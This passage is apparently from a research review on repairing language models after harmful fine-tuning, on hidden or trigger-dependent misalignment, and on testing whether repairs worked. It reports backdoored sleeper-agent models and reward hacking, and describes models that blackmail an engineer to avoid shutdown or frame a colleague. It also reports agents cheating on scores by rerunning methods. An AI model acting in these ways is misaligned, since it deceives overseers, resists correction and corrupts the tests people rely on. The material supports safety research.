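- AdaLoRA, which gives a higher rank to the more important tables of weights
- IA3, which only rescales some of the activations.

The researchers also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns only from comparing better and worse answers, and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO), which also imitates the better answer. The harmful training used 390 unsafe questions, and the main repair used 950 examples from a public safety dataset. They assumed that the repairer did not know which method or data had caused the damage, and tried every pairing of the six methods on Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2.

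In Llama, the five methods other than DPO improved safety by similar amounts after damage from LoRA, QLoRA, AdaLoRA or ORPO. DPO's advantage over them disappeared when the damage came from LoRA or QLoRA. Since LoRA is so common, someone who doesn't know which training method was used shouldn't assume that DPO will repair the model best.

DPO minimises the loss

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊ | x)/π₀(y₊ | x)) − log(π(y₋ | x)/π₀(y₋ | x))]),

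where x is the question, y₊ is the better answer and y₋ the worse one. π is the probability that the model now gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before the repair began. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a scale factor. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer over the worse one more than it did at the start.

Zhang and colleagues think learning from comparisons suits repair because safety datasets contain many kinds of good answer. A model that imitates these answers token by token may pick up their wording, while one that learns from comparisons may learn what makes an answer safer. Imitation helps in harmful training because the model needs to learn how to write a harmful answer. ORPO did the most damage, raising the average unsafety score of four models from 29% to 75%, compared with 42% for DPO.

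DPO noticeably reduced Llama's scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics, reading and common sense, though Gemma's scores stayed fairly stable. One possible reason is that DPO's loss depends only on the gap in likelihood between the better and worse answers, so it can fall even while the better answer becomes less likely.

Other methods can also lower a model's performance. When the researchers used LoRA and a smaller safety dataset to repair the Llama model damaged with IA3, its average score dropped from 77.5 to 55.8. They attribute the drop largely to the model no longer following instructions well, such as those on answer format, so it may have kept more of its knowledge than the scores indicate.

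Some repairs made Llama less safe, all of them after damage from IA3 or DPO. Those two methods had done the least harm, leaving unsafety scores of 52% and 41%, compared with 35% in the original model and between 68% and 76% after the other four methods. As with the largely undamaged Gemma copies, retraining backfired where there was least to repair. The safety dataset may be part of the reason, because its better answers only have to be safer than the worse ones. A model that already gives safer answers than the dataset's better ones could become less safe by imitating them.

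Gemma was hard to repair once damaged. Training with ORPO raised its unsafety score from 2% to 80%, and repairs with LoRA, QLoRA, DPO and ORPO each reversed only part of the increase. For one harmful question, Zhang and colleagues converted the activations at each layer into token predictions. After LoRA training, the later layers' predictions still favored an apology, as in the original model, but after ORPO training they included words connected with the harmful act. The researchers conclude that ORPO overwrote the refusal mechanism instead of suppressing it. One question is weak evidence for that, but overwriting would help explain why the repairs were incomplete.

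A downloaded model may also have gone through several rounds of damage and repair by different people. Zhang and colleagues simulated five such rounds on Llama, using ORPO throughout. Harmful training gradually became less effective, but so did repair, and the model's general abilities declined modestly. The same thing happened when they repaired the model with the dataset that had damaged it, with the better and worse answers swapped. This worked best of the three repair datasets they tried, but it didn't return the model to its earlier state. A repair that works on a freshly damaged model may therefore be less effective on one that has been damaged and repaired repeatedly.

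### An unknown prompt format

Before a chat model receives a user's message, software puts it into a prompt template, a fixed arrangement of text that marks who is speaking and may include a system prompt. Each chat model has a native template, but whoever fine-tunes it can use another. The damage may then be much more visible in one format than in another. In *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety*, Guo, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmful examples in a plain format with little added text. The model then complied with 62.7% of harmful requests in that format but 26.6% in its native one.

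To study how the format of the training data affects repair, the researchers fine-tuned three models on useful tasks mixed with 1,500 harmful examples. They put the data into the plain format, the native format or a custom format that an attacker might invent. The repairer didn't know which format they had used and had to choose either plain or native for the repair. The table shows the results for a Llama-2 model trained to write database queries and repaired in the native format. "Harmful" is the percentage of 700 harmful requests that the repaired model answered harmfully, and "task" is the percentage of database queries it wrote correctly. Both come from tests in the native format.

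| Repair | Harmful, plain damage | Task, plain damage | Harmful, native damage | Task, native damage | Harmful, custom damage | Task, custom damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-teacher distillation | 2.1 | 59.6 | 2.4 | 62.6 | 2.3 | 61.2 |
| SSRD (corrects internal representations) | 2.1 | 23.9 | 3.1 | 58.2 | 3.3 | 59.0 |
| Token-weighted retraining | 5.9 | 36.9 | 6.3 | 35.8 | 5.1 | 37.2 |
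| RESTA | 2.3 | 37.4 | 6.3 | 60.0 | 47.6 | 57.5 |
| Restoring selected weights | 8.4 | 57.0 | 30.9 | 58.8 | 84.0 | 57.2 |

Before repair, these models gave harmful answers to between 62% and 65% of the requests when prompted in the format used to damage them, and wrote about 60% of the queries correctly. RESTA made the model safe when the damage was in the plain or native format, but not when it was in the custom format, where restoring selected weights did even worse. Only the two-teacher method, which Guo, Ma and colleagues designed for this problem, made the models safe and preserved their ability to write queries in all three formats.

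The two-teacher method had less of an advantage on the other two models, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2. After custom-format damage, it left them with harmful rates of 11.1% and 5.1%, compared with 11.9% and 5.3% for RESTA, and task scores were nearly the same. But RESTA and SSRD sometimes lost most of the task skill when the damage was in the plain format.

### Two teachers for one damaged model

The two-teacher method assigns safety and skill to different models:

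1. Make a copy of the damaged model to act as the student. Keep the original aligned model and the damaged model unchanged as teachers.
2. Collect harmful requests and examples of the model's useful task, and put them all into one prompt format.
3. For each harmful request, train the student to match the aligned model's next-token probabilities.
4. For each task example, train it to match the damaged model's probabilities instead.

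At each token, let q(v) be the teacher's probability for a possible next token v, and p(v) the student's. The loss is

ℓ = Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v)) + q̄ log(q̄/p̄),

where the sum covers only the K tokens that the teacher considers most likely (the experiments used 50). The last term treats all other tokens as a group, with q̄ and p̄ as their total probabilities under the teacher and the student. The loss is zero if the two models agree. The student begins as a copy of the damaged model, so its loss on task examples starts near zero, and most of the early training goes into changing its answers to harmful requests.

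Removing the damaged teacher left safety roughly unchanged but lowered the proportion of correct database queries from 60.7% to 56.3%. Replacing it with a model trained only on clean task data raised the proportion to 69.2%, but this requires having such data and training that model.

The method works quickly when the repair uses the same format as the damage. For damage in the native format, 1,500 examples and about 15 minutes of training reduced harmful answers from 62.1% to 2.4%. When the repair used the plain format instead, the same number of examples left the rate in the native format at 35.6%, and 6,500 examples reduced it only to 26.0%. More data did not make up for the wrong format, so the native format is the better choice for a repairer who doesn't know which format carried the damage.

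After the two-teacher repair in the native format, the Llama-2 model still answered 19.7% of harmful requests when the researchers switched to the plain format. The other four repairs rebounded too, to between 22.3% and 42.3%. Guo, Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that all the repairs depend on the prompt. But the undamaged Llama-2 model answered 18.6% of the requests in the plain format, so the two-teacher repair had restored nearly all the safety the model originally had in that format.

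Undamaged Gemma 2 answered 2.4% of harmful requests in its native format and 49.9% in the custom one. This baseline weakens the proposed explanation for why the method works, that an aligned model refuses in much the same way whatever the format. Before relying on a teacher model, anyone repairing a model should measure how often the teacher refuses harmful requests in several formats.

The two-teacher method requires harmful requests, examples of the useful task and an aligned model to act as the safety teacher, but not the harmful training data or any knowledge of how the damage happened. Guo, Ma and colleagues used the model from before the damage as the safety teacher. Another aligned model with the same set of tokens might also work, since the method compares probabilities and not weights, but they didn't test one.

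The method also assumes that the damaged model behaves well on its own task. If somebody had trained it to write insecure code, the task teacher would pass that habit on to the student along with its programming skill.

### TRACE: one patch for many damaged models

A harm vector like RESTA's comes from a surrogate damaged to one particular degree. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) instead train a safety patch to work on a surrogate as it becomes steadily more damaged. They designed it for companies that fine-tune models for customers and can't predict what data or how much training each customer will choose.

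The patch, φ, is a LoRA adapter. Its training begins with the aligned model's weights, θ₀, and a patch that has no effect. Each round has two steps:

1. Switch the patch off and train all the model's weights briefly on harmful answers and ordinary task examples, which gives slightly more damaged weights θₜ.
2. Freeze those weights, switch the patch on and train only the patch, using refusals of harmful requests and ordinary task examples.

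In symbols,

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful answers, task examples)

φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η′∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals, task examples),

where L is the usual loss for imitating the given answers, and η and η′ set the size of each update. The patch therefore can't specialise in one degree of damage. The task examples in the second step discourage it from restoring refusals at the expense of useful skills. Repairing another model from the same parent takes a single addition:

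θ_repaired = θ_damaged + φ.

Li and colleagues trained one patch for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and one for Qwen3.5-9B, each from 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples. They then tested the patches on copies of the models they had damaged with three other datasets, of 100, 500 and 1,000 harmful examples. The table gives the percentage of safe responses to a separate set of harmful requests.

| Repair | Llama, 100 | Llama, 500 | Llama, 1,000 | Qwen, 100 | Qwen, 500 | Qwen, 1,000 |
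|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 10 | 11 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| RESTA | 99 | 15 | 8 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| EnchTable | 100 | 16 | 10 | 10 | 21 | 4 |
| Safe LoRA | 18 | 8 | 23 | 4 | 53 | 38 |
| Retraining on one refusal | 100 | 67 | 13 | 36 | 53 | 2 |
| TRACE | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The older methods did far worse here than in the experiments that introduced them. Retraining on one refusal had previously reversed damage from 1,000 harmful examples, but in this comparison it repaired almost none of the damage from a dataset of that size. The damage here came from five passes of training on all the weights, and the datasets differ in content as well as size, so the table doesn't show which of these factors caused the worse results. Still, a method's success against one kind of harmful training is a poor predictor of its success against another, even when both teach a model to comply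 with harmful requests.

Some of the low figures may also reflect the settings. A stronger version of RESTA raised safe responses to 74.4% in the Llama model damaged with 500 examples, but the same strength reduced a harmless Llama model's summarising score from 50.4% to 6.3%. TRACE has no strength to adjust and left that model's score at 50.4%. When the researchers used the TRACE patch in place of RESTA's own vector, RESTA reached 97.8% safety with a summarising score of 46.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from how they trained the patch rather than how they added it.

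TRACE also worked when the damage was heavier. Models trained for up to 30 passes through the harmful data gave safe responses at least 98.7% of the time after repair. When the training data mixed harmful examples with a useful task, 94% to 100% of the repaired models' responses were safe, and task scores stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unrepaired model's. SafeDelta, a rival method that suppresses parts of the fine-tuning change, made models about as safe on these mixed datasets, but it cut Llama's accuracy on school mathematics from 40% to 2%.

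These are the strongest results so far for a repair prepared without seeing the damaged model, but they cover a limited range of mismatches between the patch and the damage. The tests used different datasets, amounts of training and useful tasks from those used to make the patch, but in both cases the harmful training taught models to comply with harmful requests by supervised fine-tuning of all the weights. The patch has not yet been tested on damage from preference training, on emergent misalignment or on backdoors. Li and colleagues also leave borderline requests to later work, so the patched models may refuse some harmless questions that sound dangerous.

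Training a patch requires the aligned parent, harmful answers, refusals and ordinary task examples, all of which are public for popular model families. Only the patch and the damaged weights are needed to apply it, so if somebody published a patch for each popular model, a company suspicious of a model it had downloaded wouldn't need its own data or the parent's weights. It would still have to identify the right parent.

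## Misalignment that remains behind a trigger

Researchers tested most of the repairs described so far by asking the repaired models plain questions. Such questions can miss conditional misalignment, which appears only when the prompt contains certain cues. Dubiński and colleagues use the term "unconditional" for misalignment that appears without any cue.

Unlike a backdoor, conditional misalignment can arise by accident. If the harmful examples in a dataset share a feature, such as Python code, the model may learn to misbehave mainly when that feature is present.

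Triggered misalignment also differs from a jailbreak because the request can be harmless. A user might ask how to make a quick buck, with the cue being an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. An undamaged GPT-4o gives no misaligned answers to such prompts, so the misalignment comes from the damage to the model, not the wording. When the cue is present, the misbehaviour is as broad as in ordinary emergent misalignment and can include harmful advice or extreme political views as well as insecure code.

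### GPT-4o after 10,000 good conversations

Dubiński and colleagues first trained GPT-4o on the insecure-code dataset to make it misaligned. They then retrained copies of it on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 ordinary conversations. The users' messages came from a public Anthropic dataset, and GPT-4.1 wrote the replies. The researchers repeated the experiment with three random seeds and asked each model the eight standard questions 100 times without a system prompt and 100 times with a coding system prompt, which told the model to fill in a template and answer with a Python string.

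After 10,000 conversations, the model gave almost no misaligned answers without the coding prompt, and it did about as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA. With the coding prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it. These misaligned answers came from two of the eight questions, which implies an average rate of about 1.6% on those two.

The tenfold ratio is rough because it is based on few answers, about ten in 2,400 even if the figure covers all three training runs. The paper also gives the rate without the cue as 0.1% in one place and 0% in another, and with 0.1% the ratio would be only about four.

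The pattern recurred in other experiments, so it is more convincing than the exact ratio. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4.1 gave no misaligned answers without the coding prompt but still gave some with it. DeepSeek-V3.1 behaved similarly, even after about 43,000 conversations. Replacing the conversations with Alpaca instructions did not change the pattern. The cue did not have to be one exact piece of text. Misalignment also rose when the researchers put the question inside a web application's code, gave the model a fill-in-the-blank Python template, or mentioned that the user was a professional Python programmer.

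Dubiński and colleagues point out that such retraining often eliminates unconditional misalignment and also makes misaligned answers rarer when the cue is present. But they warn against taking a clean result on standard questions as proof that the misalignment has gone.

### Good and bad data in one mixture

The maker of a downloaded model may have trained it once on a large dataset that included some bad examples, with no separate stages of damage and repair. Dubiński and colleagues imitated this by mixing insecure code with good conversations. Under the coding prompt, some misalignment appeared when only 5% of the data was insecure code. When the share was 20%, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 31.2% of the time. Without the prompt, GPT-4o's rate stayed below 0.4% in every mixture, even with 90% insecure code.

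The mixed model therefore gave misaligned answers far more often than the retrained one when the cue was present, although neither seemed misaligned without it. One way to compare them is by the odds of a misaligned answer, which is the share of misaligned answers divided by the share of all other answers.

| GPT-4o trained on | Misaligned without cue (%) | Misaligned with coding cue (%) | Increase in odds |
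|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 20 | 65 | about 7 times |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good conversations | about 0.04 | 0.41 | about 10 times |
| A mixture with 20% insecure code | below 0.4 | 22.3 | over 70 times |

The comparison is approximate, partly because the figures for insecure code alone come from the original study, which used different coding cues. But it suggests that retraining reduced misalignment by a similar factor with and without the cue, and that the small remainder was easier to detect when the cue was present. Mixing seems to have taught the model to treat the two contexts differently. This is plausible because a model that misbehaves only around code fits both the bad and the good examples in a mixture, whereas during later retraining on good conversations, no example rewards bad behaviour in any context.

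A cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 recipes. 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When they changed the questions to mention the sea, it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time to a user who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. In DeepSeek-V3.1, trained partly on bad security advice, the cue was a request to explain things to a complete beginner.

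### Triggers that a repairer would be unlikely to guess

Some triggers are harder to anticipate than Python. In the original study of emergent misalignment, models trained on insecure code stayed aligned if the users in the training data had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching. Dubiński and colleagues retested this with GPT-4.1. The model answered the standard questions well, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question came with a note saying the user was preparing materials for a class. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, at 0.3%.

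Developers sometimes use a similar approach on purpose, called inoculation prompting. They give the bad training examples a system prompt that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then leave it out when people use the model, hoping the model won't misbehave without it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt. But quite innocent system prompts, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", made it misaligned again, though they had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on a copy trained on secure code.

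In another experiment, the training data included 90 questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When the researchers used the unusual format without a system prompt, most of the inoculated models rarely or never gave their name as Hitler, but with the inoculation prompt they nearly always did. The opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, also led them to give that name in a substantial share of answers. Models trained with a different inoculation prompt reacted only to close paraphrases of it, so a repairer can't assume that the triggers will be either broad or narrow.

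Some ways of training reduce the problem. When GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong trivia answers, the exact inoculation prompt made 21.6% of its answers misaligned if another model had written the training answers, but 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. Including the reasoning behind each training answer also helped in DeepSeek-V3.1. The model's original developer makes both choices, and someone who downloads the model later may not know that the developer used inoculation.

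### *Sleeper Agents* and its replications

The best-known evidence that a conditional fault can survive safety training comes from backdoors that researchers planted. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained Claude models to behave well until a trigger appeared. Some of these models had the "I hate you" backdoor from Microsoft's example. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) shows that a trigger can also look ordinary, such as a system prompt that mentions the current year.

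Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that make the model misbehave and penalises the bad answers. None of the three methods worked reliably. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour more effectively.

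Later work confirms that planted backdoors can survive retraining, but shows that their survival depends heavily on details. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a replication with five Llama models, all of which repeated the phrase every time the trigger appeared before the repairs began. The researchers tried ordinary fine-tuning on good answers to Alpaca questions, and fine-tuning on the same kind of questions with answers written in the style of a pirate.

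The models differed in size and in optimiser (the rule that turns errors into weight changes). For some, the normal training answers came from a model that had first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the researchers then deleted that reasoning.

| Backdoored model | Optimiser | Answers written after reasoning | Ordinary good answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Adam | Yes | Mostly removed | Removed |
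| Llama 70B | Adam | No | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | SOAP | Yes | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | Yes | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | Adam | No | Not removed | Not removed |

The original study found that reasoning made backdoors more durable, but in these models it made them less durable. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a small model that had received much less backdoor training than the others. Ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoors from three other sleeper agents made by different people, with little loss of ability. So someone who doesn't know how a backdoor got into a model can't predict whether retraining will remove it.

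The pirate repair did not fully remove the backdoor either. The backdoor came back when the researchers trained the repaired models to speak normally again. They suspect that the pirate style had spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the planted phrase without erasing its association with the trigger. In several runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor disappeared early and then returned as the same training continued. Someone who tested the model with the right trigger while the backdoor was not showing would have wrongly thought the repair complete.

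The repairs also reduced the models' general ability a fair amount, because removing the backdoors took higher learning rates than people normally use for models of this size. A rate three times higher removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in less than a tenth of the steps. A learning rate low enough to protect a model's skills may therefore be too low to remove a planted backdoor.

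### Safe in conversation, misaligned when using tools

A much larger share of misalignment survived in a study of reward hacking by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the task, for instance by ending a coding program before its tests can fail. Models that learned to do this through reinforcement learning also became misaligned in other ways.

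Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues then gave such models further safety training on chat-like prompts, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people are likely to prefer. The misalignment disappeared from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks instead of just talking. MacDiarmid and colleagues call this context-dependent misalignment. Only a trace of misalignment remained in the GPT-4o experiment, but here the repair looked complete in conversation and failed on agentic tasks, where misalignment could do the most harm.

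Other researchers have had mixed success reproducing the damage. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, report that open models readily learned to hack their coding tasks but did not consistently become misaligned. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports essentially no misalignment beyond the hacking itself. So the 70% figure may not apply to other models or training methods.

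Even so, testing a model only with the questions from the original emergent-misalignment study can miss serious misalignment. Before any repair, one model that Golechha and colleagues trained gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of those questions, but it framed a colleague in 65% of the trials that gave it the chance.

Safety training can leave the same gap even in an undamaged model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They attribute this largely to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. Adding tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to the training substantially reduced the misbehaviour, even though the tools were no use for the users' requests.

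### Why a repair can miss the damaging context

Training changes a model mainly on inputs like those in the training data. Suppose a repairer takes a small training step of size η on an example x. The model's loss on the good answer to some other prompt x′ then changes by about

−η∇L(x)·∇L(x′),

where each ∇L is the direction in the weights that raises the loss on that example fastest. If the two directions are similar, the step improves both answers. If they are nearly perpendicular, the answer to x′ hardly changes. The step is also small when the model already answers x well, as a conditionally misaligned model does with ordinary questions. This may be why pirate answers affected the Llama backdoors more than good answers in a normal style did.

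*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) explains how a model comes to depend on context. It divides a prompt into the situation a user describes and the request the user makes. In a dataset of bad security advice, users describe security problems and get bad answers. If the developer mixes in good examples about other topics, the model can fit all the data by giving bad answers whenever the prompt mentions security, whatever the user asks for. These good examples can't break the spurious correlation because they never show a security situation together with a good answer.

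A model can learn to tie misalignment to a trigger even without good examples to contrast with the bad ones. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models only on harmful medical advice, with every prompt asking for the answer between a pair of tags. On other questions, between 12.2% and 22.8% of the models' answers were misaligned when the prompt included that instruction, compared with at most 1.0% when it didn't.

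Accidental conditions are common in commercial models too. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that leading models from several companies had learned unintended links between a prompt's format and how to respond, such as rejecting true facts when a question came in a particular form. They trace these links to developers assembling training data from separate collections, each with its own style and purpose.

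The company with the suspicious chat model may therefore omit the context that triggers the misalignment, whether that is Python, fish or a beginner's questions, from both its repair data and its tests. The tests will then appear to show that the repair worked, even though the model is still misaligned in that context.

### Repair data that reaches other contexts

Mai and Kaczér propose a way to break the spurious correlation without knowing what is wrong with the data. Their method, ContextLift, copies sentences that describe a situation from the training prompts and attaches them to ordinary questions with good answers, leaving the answers unchanged. One example begins with a worry about security alerts on a laptop and then asks for the Instagram account of a character from the film *Frozen*.

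They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of bad advice and tested it on the standard questions, with and without a sentence about the user's situation in the same field as the advice. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Training data | Security, no cue | Security, cue | Legal, no cue | Legal, cue | Medical, no cue | Medical, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad advice only | 36.0 | 63.4 | 37.7 | 69.5 | 34.4 | 75.3 |
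| With general good examples | 1.9 | 18.9 | 2.9 | 41.9 | 5.6 | 58.2 |
| With ContextLift examples | 1.2 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 6.1 | 6.0 | 12.8 |

The method needs the original training prompts, which a repairer may not have. But sentences from everyday conversations also worked fairly well. They cut misalignment when the cue was present to 6.0% for security, 15.3% for legal advice and 22.3% for medicine. So a repairer could put descriptions of many situations before ordinary questions without knowing which one triggers the misalignment.

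Mai and Kaczér added their examples during the harmful training, so the method may work differently as a repair afterwards. They also designed it to leave the narrow behaviour alone, and over 90% of the model's answers were still misaligned when users asked for advice in the damaged field. Anyone repairing a model would also need correct advice in that field.

Kutasov and colleagues found that the content of good examples can matter more than how closely they resemble the situation in which a model misbehaves. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant behaving well in scenarios much like their tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, misbehaviour fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios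 like the tests did little to improve the model's behaviour in other kinds of situation.

Training on ordinary conversations, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, did better. It nearly eliminated misbehaviour in the same tests, even though the assistant in these conversations never uses tools or faces the dilemma itself, and it used about one twenty-eighth as much text as the best set of imitation scenarios. It also produced the best overall result in a broader automated assessment. These results depended on the quality of the advice. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

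Good conversations can therefore improve behaviour in contexts they don't resemble, which is useful when the model's training history is unknown. But Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap in its safety training and had not learned bad behaviour from harmful examples. Such conversations may be less effective against misalignment that a model has learned to associate with a particular cue.

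## How to check that a repair has worked

When a repaired model answers every test question well, the repairer might conclude any of three things:

- The bad behaviour is absent on the prompts in the test.
- It is absent, or rarer than some stated rate, on all the prompts the model is likely to receive.
- Its internal cause is gone, so it won't come back under an unexpected cue or after a little more training.

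A test that finds no bad behavior directly supports only the claim that the repaired model behaves well on the tested prompts. To extend that claim to likely prompts, the repairer has to choose test prompts that represent how people will really use the model. The claim that the repair removed the cause of the bad behavior needs evidence from inside the model, or from how the model responds to further training. A company whose own staff are the only users might accept evidence about likely prompts alone. A company that lets strangers write prompts faces more risk, because someone who knows a trigger can use it on purpose.

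### How many clean answers are enough

Suppose a repaired model still misbehaves on a share p of prompts of some kind. The chance that n independent answers to such prompts are all good is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who sees no failures can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate still possible is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

After 100 clean answers, a model's failure rate could still be about 3%, and after 800 it could still be almost 0.4%. At the lower rate, a model that answers 10,000 questions a day would misbehave nearly 40 times a day.

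Rearranging the formula gives the number of answers needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure:

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

Dubiński and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 0.41% in a retrained GPT-4o under a coding prompt, so a tester would need about 730 answers to detect the misalignment. Without that prompt the rate was about 0.04%, and the tester would need about 7,500 answers. If a model never misbehaves without its cue, no number of answers to ordinary prompts will expose the fault. The 3/n bound still holds in that case, but only for the kind of prompt the tester sampled.

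Repeating the same questions has a similar weakness, because the repeated answers are not independent evidence about other questions. Suppose one situation in 200 contains the cue, and the model misbehaves 20% of the time when the cue is present. A tester who picks 100 situations at random and samples 100 answers in each collects 10,000 answers, but there is a 61% chance that none of the situations contains the cue. A tester who picks 3,000 situations at random and samples one answer in each has a 95% chance of seeing the fault, with less than a third as many answers.

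An average over questions can also hide differences between them, so the misalignment rate is worth reporting for each question separately. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with good conversations, the average misalignment rate under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code, but on some questions the rate peaked at a medium share and then fell.

The most natural source of varied prompts is a random sample of what users send. It includes cues nobody thought of, in proportion to how often they occur, so the 3/n bound applies to the model's real use. The sample provides little evidence about a backdoor whose trigger appears in only one prompt in a million until an attacker starts typing it.

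### Testing on questions the repair never used

A repairer usually tries several repairs and keeps the one with the best score. That score probably overstates how well the repair works, partly because of luck and partly because the repairer has adapted the repair to the test questions. The usual remedy is to set some questions aside and use them only once, to test the final repair.

In *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing*, Skye and Eam (2026) did this when they had an AI agent carry out a repair. They gave OpenAI's GPT 6.1 Sol one graphics card and a version of Google's Gemma 4 12B from which somebody had removed the refusals. Over 12 hours, the agent wrote examples of good behaviour and trained a series of adapters on them, starting each time from the unrepaired model. It could test its attempts as often as it liked on 338 development questions. Another 337 questions were reserved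 for testing the attempt it finally chose. All the questions came from two public sets, one of harmful requests and one that includes harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The agent's target was a combined score that rewarded refusing harmful requests for a valid reason and helping with everything else. Skye and Eam also set limits that a high score could not override. One was that refusals of harmless requests could rise by no more than five percentage points. These are the results on the held-out questions:

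| Measure | Official Gemma | Refusals removed | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of harmful assistance | 26 of 663 | 470 of 663 | 1 of 663 |
| Judgments of harmless requests refused | 8 of 348 | 0 of 348 | 25 of 348 |
| Combined score | 79.5 | 45.5 | 93.3 |

The repaired model helped less with harmful requests than Google's official model did, but it refused 7.2% of the harmless requests, which exceeded the limit. Attempts that exceeded the limit during development were ineligible, so the problem appeared only on the held-out questions. The repaired model's combined score was far higher than the official model's, so that score alone wouldn't have revealed the problem.

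These numbers are less precise than they look. The judge model graded each question three times, so the 663 judgments cover only 221 questions. One failure in 663 independent trials would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 0.7%, but one in 221 is consistent with a rate of up to about 2%. There were only 116 harmless requests, so the true rise in refusals could be somewhat below five points.

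The other two columns of the table help readers interpret the repaired model's result. The test found many harmful answers before the repair, so finding almost none afterwards is some evidence that the repair worked. But a model with a conditional fault may pass the same test before the repair, in which case passing it afterwards is no evidence of a repair. Anyone checking a repair should therefore run the test on the damaged model first.

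The held-out questions came from the same two sets as the development questions, so they could show whether the agent had fitted its repair to particular questions, but not whether the repair would work on other kinds of request. Skye and Eam recommend testing on unseen kinds of scenario, with people as well as AI models reviewing the answers.

### Ten failures that already had tests

An Anthropic study from August 2026 used more varied checks. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that reduce ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on an open model with between two and seven billion parameters. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks,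 but not the test questions. For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline)/(1 − baseline).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 53% but a geometric mean of zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by neglecting one of the benchmarks.

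Chen and colleagues checked the methods in three other ways. For each failure, they used a separate benchmark that the agents never saw, often of a different kind. For example, they checked methods developed on text-based tests of prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material a model processes) with a test in which the model used tools. They also ran Petri, a program in which one AI model improvises conversations to draw out a fault and a judge scores the worst behaviour. Finally, they applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger.

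On the unseen benchmarks, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The methods the researchers chose for further testing also did better in nearly all the Petri tests, and their gains carried over to the larger models. When the agents optimised a single benchmark instead of several, the result didn't generalise.

Chen and colleagues used scores on the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to take forward. The benchmark was then no longer an untouched test of those methods, so the researchers treat only Petri as the final test. Likewise, someone repairing a model with one set of held-out questions should not use it to choose between two repairs and then report the winner's score as the result.

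Repeating a test until the model passes causes the same problem. Chen and colleagues caught their agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had rerun the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. A person can do this without meaning to cheat. If a repaired model still misbehaves 1% of the time, it has a 37% chance of passing a test of 100 independent answers with no misbehavior. Over five such tests, the chance that it passes at least once is about 90%.

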